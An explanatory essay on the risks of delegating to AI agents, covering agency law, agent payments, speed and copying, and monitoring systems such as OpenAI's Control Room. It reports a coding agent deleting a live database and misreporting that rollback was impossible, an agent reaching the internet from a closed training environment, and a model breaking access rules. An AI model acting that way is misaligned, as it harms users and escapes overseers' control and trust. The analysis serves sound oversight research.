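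AI agents can send emails, make payments and delete data. Recalling an email rarely works once it has left the sender's system, and many instant bank transfers are final. Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives somewhere the agent couldn't reach. The agent may also be wrong about what can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

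Software can make some of these final steps temporarily reversible. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send", and a file system can move files to a bin for 30 days instead of erasing them. An organisation can impose similar delays on an AI agent without the agent's cooperation. Like the skip in the car park, these delays work even if the agent has misunderstood what it was meant to do. But a 30-second delay helps only if somebody is watching, and a longer one gives up part of the speed that made the agent attractive.

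*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The argument from human delegation relies on the idea that people who can still step in don't have to be so sure. Whether they can step in depends more on the action than on the agent, so the same model may be safe to trust with drafting a contract but not with signing it.

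### Whether agency law fits AI

Agency law assumes that the agent is a person or an organisation. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, but qualifies this with the words "at present". Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't legally be agents, although some scholars disagree. One compromise would apply agency law more readily as systems become more autonomous. Kolt uses the law to identify problems with AI agents, not to decide who would win a lawsuit.

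If the law treats an AI agent as only a tool, it probably treats the agent's mistakes as the user's. Someone whose AI ordered 200 packs by mistake might find it as hard to escape the contract as someone who had typed the wrong number. Laws in nearly every American state allow software to form a contract without a person reviewing it. The user also can't recover the loss from the software, as a firm could from a careless clerk, because the software has no money. The developer has money, but its terms of service may limit what it owes.

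Treating the AI as a legal agent wouldn't clearly be better. A supplier can sue a human agent who exceeds both actual and apparent authority, but might have nobody to sue if the agent is an AI. Kolt also cites the worry that companies could reduce their liability by supervising their AI less, because a principal's liability for harm an agent causes depends partly on how closely the principal controls the agent. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

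Kolt also argues that rewards and penalties often target the wrong problem, since an AI agent may fail because it lacks competence, not motivation. A clerk who has to pay for mistakes has a reason to check the pack size next time, but a penalty affects an AI agent only if its developer has to pay and changes the training in response.

Courts have had few chances to rule on this. In the best-known case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt, a passenger in British Columbia, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and got no refund.

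Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

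The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't have to decide under agency law whether the chatbot had authority to offer the discount. Its small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. Still, the outcome resembles apparent authority, because the airline put the chatbot in front of its customers and had to compensate one who reasonably believed it. Air Canada could correct the chatbot afterwards, but the correction came too late for a passenger who had already flown.

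### Who pays when a shopping agent gets it wrong

In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an AI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They argue that existing payment systems can handle many such mistaken purchases, because a card company can often reverse a payment (a "chargeback") if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. Credit limits and identity checks should also block the most extreme purchases.

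Payment rules from 2026 make it less certain that a shopper can reverse an agent's mistaken purchase. Visa's rules of October 24 make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider and create no special procedure for disputing them, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight chargebacks. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Whether a shopper has to pay for an order the agent misread could therefore depend on the card.

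The law leaves open much about when a purchase by an AI agent can be undone. In the United States, a credit-card purchase counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Customers who give an AI agent their card number may have given it such authority. Chargeflow notes that regulators haven't yet applied this test to AI agents, and that as of November 2026 no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by AI agents. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first. The existing 14-day right of return may protect European shoppers better than any of these rules, because they don't have to prove what they told the agent.

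With card payments, the main difficulty is proving what the customer authorised. When a cardholder reports an unauthorised payment, the bank usually refunds it and can then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant shows that the customer authorised the purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a merchant could show this when an AI agent placed the order. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may be able to see what the agent spent but not what the shopper allowed.

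Visa now requires companies that run shopping agents to verify the user's instruction, limit transactions to what the user delegated and keep records, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin. Customers can still sue such a company for exceeding the authority they gave it. Records and limits will help most when an agent breaks an explicit rule, such as a $1,000 cap. A saved instruction to "order 200 archive boxes from the usual supplier" proves that the customer wanted 200 boxes, but one that reads "200 of the usual" proves very little, and the two sides must again argue about what was reasonable.

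Some institutions choose not to take the risk. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase began blocking AI agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

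## What speed, copying and greater ability change

A delay or a right to cancel gives the principal time to notice a mistake. How long that time can reasonably be depends on how fast the agent works and how many copies are working.

### Harm before anyone steps in

The harm an agent does before its principal corrects it is roughly

copies × actions per hour × share of actions that are wrong × harm per wrong action × hours to notice and halt

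Suppose a contractor sorts the bank's scanned files and permanently deletes 20 an hour. One in 20 of the deleted files is one the bank needed, and losing it costs the bank $100. If a manager stops the work after four hours, the contractor has deleted 80 files, four of them wrongly, and the bank has lost $400. An AI agent with the same error rate might delete files 1,000 times faster.

| Agent | Time until the halt | Files deleted | Harm |
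|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor | 4 hours | 80 | $400 |
| One AI agent | 4 hours | 80,000 | $400,000 |
| Ten copies of the AI agent | 35 seconds | 1,944 | $9,722 |
| One AI agent | 35 seconds | 194 | $972 |
| One AI agent | 14.4 seconds | 80 | $400 |

For the harm to be no greater than the contractor's, the AI agent must be stopped 1,000 times faster, and ten copies must be stopped within about 1.4 seconds.

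The formula is crude. Harm stops growing once nothing is left to delete, and it can grow faster than the number of errors if later deletions destroy the records staff would have used to replace what was deleted earlier.

The AI agent is no worse than the contractor per file, so the manager could make it pause for a check after every 80 files. If each check takes ten minutes, the agent spends about 98% of its time waiting but gets through 23 times as many files as the contractor. However, the manager then spends all day checking files.

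### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and nobody had checked. Customers' orders set off an old routine on that server. The routine no longer kept count of the shares it had traded, so it went on trading after each order was complete.

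In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The loss averaged only about $115 per trade, but at roughly 1,500 trades a second it came to about $170,000 a second. A clerk making one such mistake a minute would need more than 30 working years to make as many.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up. Their monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits and fell behind under the volume of trades. Knight had no procedures for this kind of emergency, so technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. One attempted fix removed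 the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old routine there too.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the program almost at once.

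The program was ordinary software with a fault, not an agent that had misunderstood its principal. Speed has the same effect in both cases, though a misunderstanding may be much harder to spot than an account thousands of times over its limit.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in that time.

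*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes monitoring models that check each job's reasoning and actions and can pause the job themselves if the risk looks serious enough. The system then refuses the paused job's next request for output from the model. If the system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it refuses all requests for model output until it is working again.

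The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment on September 20, 2026. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

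A halt that began when the alert was acknowledged and took 35 seconds would have cut the total from about 162 minutes to under 16. An instant halt would have saved only those 35 seconds, because nearly all the remaining time was spent noticing and responding to the alert.

That agent had crossed a boundary that a machine could check. If an agent instead deletes the wrong files in a folder it is allowed to use, it crosses no such boundary, and weeks may pass before anyone decides to intervene. OpenAI's figure also covers only research jobs, and 凤凰网 reports that the company handles its public services separately.

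### One misreading in many copies

Suppose a firm hires 100 contractors to clear the rubbish from its 100 offices, one per office, and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking old tax records for rubbish. On average five offices lose their records, and the chance that more than ten do is about 1%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead and all read the instruction the same way, there is a 5% chance that every office loses its records and a 95% chance that none does. The average is still five, but a firm that could cope with losing the records of five offices might not survive losing them all.

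Copying also stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose 100 clerks each misjudge how many archive boxes their office needs, typically by ten too many or ten too few. The firm's total order will typically be wrong by about 100 boxes, but it will be wrong by 1,000 if the clerks are replaced by 100 copies that all make the same misjudgement.

Real cases fall between these extremes. People share blind spots. Politicians in both parties, for example, overestimated support for conservative policies. Copies of one model also don't always act alike, and DeepSeek V4 Pro broke the access rules in only some of its runs of the website traffic task.

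Shared errors also weaken review, since a second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges are wrong together. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, even when the models came from different companies.

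A correlation of 0.21 sounds low, but it matters a lot for a large panel. If a principal averages the verdicts of n equally reliable judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of extra judges can raise this above 4.8. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. For a misunderstanding, somebody who knows what the principal wants has to supply those answers.

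Using a different kind of reviewer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at higher effort settings. Possible causes include similar training and unwritten conventions. A reviewer from another company can correct for the first only if its training differs, and can't correct for the second.

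### When one failure makes the next more likely

The earlier calculation of expected loss treated asking and review as independent, but a confident misreading weakens both. An agent that is sure of its reading doesn't ask, and its report contains no sign of doubt that might alert a reviewer.

In that example, the agent asked about half of its misreadings, review caught half of the rest, and the expected loss was 1 unit per task. If the agent asks about only a tenth of them (a = 0.1) and review catches only a fifth of the rest (d = 0.2), the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 100, or about 2.9 units. If the errors are also found so late that the principal can recover only 20% of the harm instead of 80%, the expected loss rises to about 11.5 units.

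Average figures can hide this problem. Suppose half of all misreadings are hesitant, and the agent asks about 90% of these while a reviewer would catch 80%. The other half are confident, and the lower figures above apply to them. Over all misreadings, the agent still asks about half and a reviewer would still catch half. But 37% get past both instead of 25%, so the expected loss is about 1.5 units instead of 1, and confident misreadings cause 97% of that loss.

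A firm that tested its reviewers on a fair mixture of planted errors would therefore overestimate how many misreadings they catch. The reviewers would catch 50% of the planted errors but only 26% of the misreadings that reached them, because the agent would already have asked about most of the easy ones.

A 30-day hold on deleted files avoids part of this problem, because it applies however sure the agent was.

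### Agents more capable than their principals

Greater ability could make misunderstandings rarer but more harmful. Robin Hanson disagreed with Carlier and Davidson about whether economics offers any insight into which effect would outweigh the other.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that the losses from delegation plausibly grow in proportion to what it achieves. If agents did twice as much for their principals, about twice as much value would be lost, and the principals would still gain overall. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions and agents who are difficult to replace, but greater intelligence isn't among them. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are still modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune, and doubted that cleverer helpers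 would leave the child worse off.

In their 2020 reply, Carlier and Davidson pointed out that the principals in these models are usually perfectly rational too. They searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also warned that results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it is easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards an agent for doing something disastrous. Economists may have seen little reason to study such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions.

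Hanson answered that real principals are unaware of many things, so economists would have had good reason to write better models if the ones that ignored this explained real agency problems badly. Hanson also said that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents already existed and didn't show huge losses. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson linked to three papers, but the reader reported that none of them fitted that description.

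Other critics pointed out that advisers have overthrown many child rulers. One participant replied that people have overthrown adult rulers too, so the useful comparison is how often each happens. More recently, Kolt has called principal–agent theory a robust framework for thinking about AI agents, but questions whether its usual remedies, such as monitoring, will work on agents this fast and numerous.

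Carlier and Davidson seem right that the existing models can't settle whether greater ability makes delegation worse, since very few include a principal who understands much less than the agent. Hanson therefore can't count the literature as strong evidence against that view, though this gap doesn't show the view is correct.

The exchange was also mainly about agents with interests of their own. If the young king's regent is sincere, greater ability makes the regent more likely to work out what the king wants, but also makes any misreading more dangerous. A brilliant regent who wrongly believes the king wants military glory can start a war that a mediocre one could never have organised. If greater ability makes each misreading ten times as harmful, misreadings have to become ten times rarer to keep the expected loss the same. The benefits may grow as well, as Hanson expects, but the principal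 would still face rarer but larger disasters.

A principal may be unable to detect some errors alone. A king, for example, can't tell whether a 300-page treaty gives away something he would have wanted to keep. He can ask a second expert or wait to see the consequences. A second AI expert helps less if it shares the first one's errors, and waiting is safe only if somebody can repair the harm.

### Where AI agents are easier to correct

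Speed and copying can also help the principal. If a firm finds that one of its 100 contractors has thrown away tax records, it has to phone the other 99, which takes about five hours at three minutes a call. A central system could stop 100 copies of an AI agent in seconds.

A misreading that all the copies share is also easier to discover. If each office independently has a 5% chance of noticing it on the first day, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is over 99%. A firm that acts on the first complaint could save the records that the other offices haven't yet destroyed.

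A firm can check its agents' logs to find where else the same thing happened. A contractor may not remember which boxes they took to the tip in March, but if the logs are complete, the firm can list every file its agents deleted, along with any reason the agents recorded.

Developers can also repeat a task exactly. Nobody can test a contractor twice on the same storage room, because the second time the contractor knows what is in the boxes. With an AI agent, developers can restore the files, change one sentence of the instruction and run the task again without the agent remembering the first attempt. If the agent loses the records in 15 of 300 runs with the original wording and in none of 300 with new wording, the developers have good evidence that the wording mattered. But they can test only the situations they think to set up.

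Software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people refused fewer of them as a session went on, while the automated check blocked the same share throughout. An AI reviewer can read the ten-thousandth file as closely as the first, but it may also miss the same kind of error in every file.

Asking questions may also become cheaper. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents reduce the cost of finding out what people want. An agent can find the relevant pages, set out two options and ask for a one-word answer. If this cuts the cost of a question from $20 to $2, and a mistake would do $10,000 of harm that asking would prevent, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 5,000, instead of one in 500.

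Copies of an agent can also share answers. One answer about how long the law requires firms to keep tax papers is enough for all 100 offices if they are in the same country. Each office still has to find out whether a particular box holds the only copies of its papers.

A correction can reach every copy of an AI at once, whereas correcting 100 contractors might take 100 conversations, and some would forget. A mistaken correction spreads just as fast. Knight's technicians spread a fault to seven more servers when they tried to fix it. Trying a correction on a few copies first would reveal such a mistake, but the other copies would keep making the original error during the trial.

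### What the human record leaves out

The record of delegation between people looks better than it should, partly because arrangements that fail badly tend to disappear. Suppose 500 firms delegate carefully and have a 1% chance each year of a mistake that closes them, while another 500 delegate carelessly and have a 20% chance. The average annual risk starts at 10.5%. After ten years, about 452 careful firms and 54 careless ones are left, and their average risk is about 3%. Anyone who studied only these survivors would think delegation more than three times as safe as it was for the original 1,000 firms. Knight's parent company merged with a rival within a year of the trading disaster, so a survey of today's brokers wouldn't find it under its old name.

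This filtering is also a good reason to trust practices that have lasted. Requiring a second signature on large payments probably survived partly because it works, at least when people make the payments. Arrangements for AI agents have been tested this way for only a few years, so a firm that sets one up now is more like one of the original 1,000 firms than one of the 506 survivors.

Published cases of AI failure have the opposite bias. OpenAI and Anthropic report incidents in which their agents went wrong, but nobody writes a report when an agent completes a routine task correctly. Comparing those incidents with everyday experience of employees would make AI agents look worse than they are.

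Harm that nobody notices makes both records look better than they are. Susan's hospital, for example, counted her operation as a success. If principals notice only one in five serious misjudgements, a recorded rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%. An AI agent could build up an equally impressive record because its misjudgements go unnoticed.

Human agents also have values and legal duties that researchers can't remove. A study can compare hospitals where junior doctors must call a senior with hospitals where they don't have to, but the juniors in both would be horrified to harm a patient and could be sued if they did. The comparison therefore can't show how well the rule would work on an agent that wouldn't be horrified and couldn't be sued. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines the liability problems that arise when people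 delegate to AI agents, which, unlike junior doctors, have no money or licence to lose.

Knight's program had no values or legal duties. A human trader who had already filled a customer's order would probably have stopped, or at least wondered why the order was still open, even without a rule requiring it. But Knight also lacked an automatic limit, useful alarms and a plan for disconnecting the program, so we can't tell from its losses whether good safeguards would have been enough without a trader's common sense.
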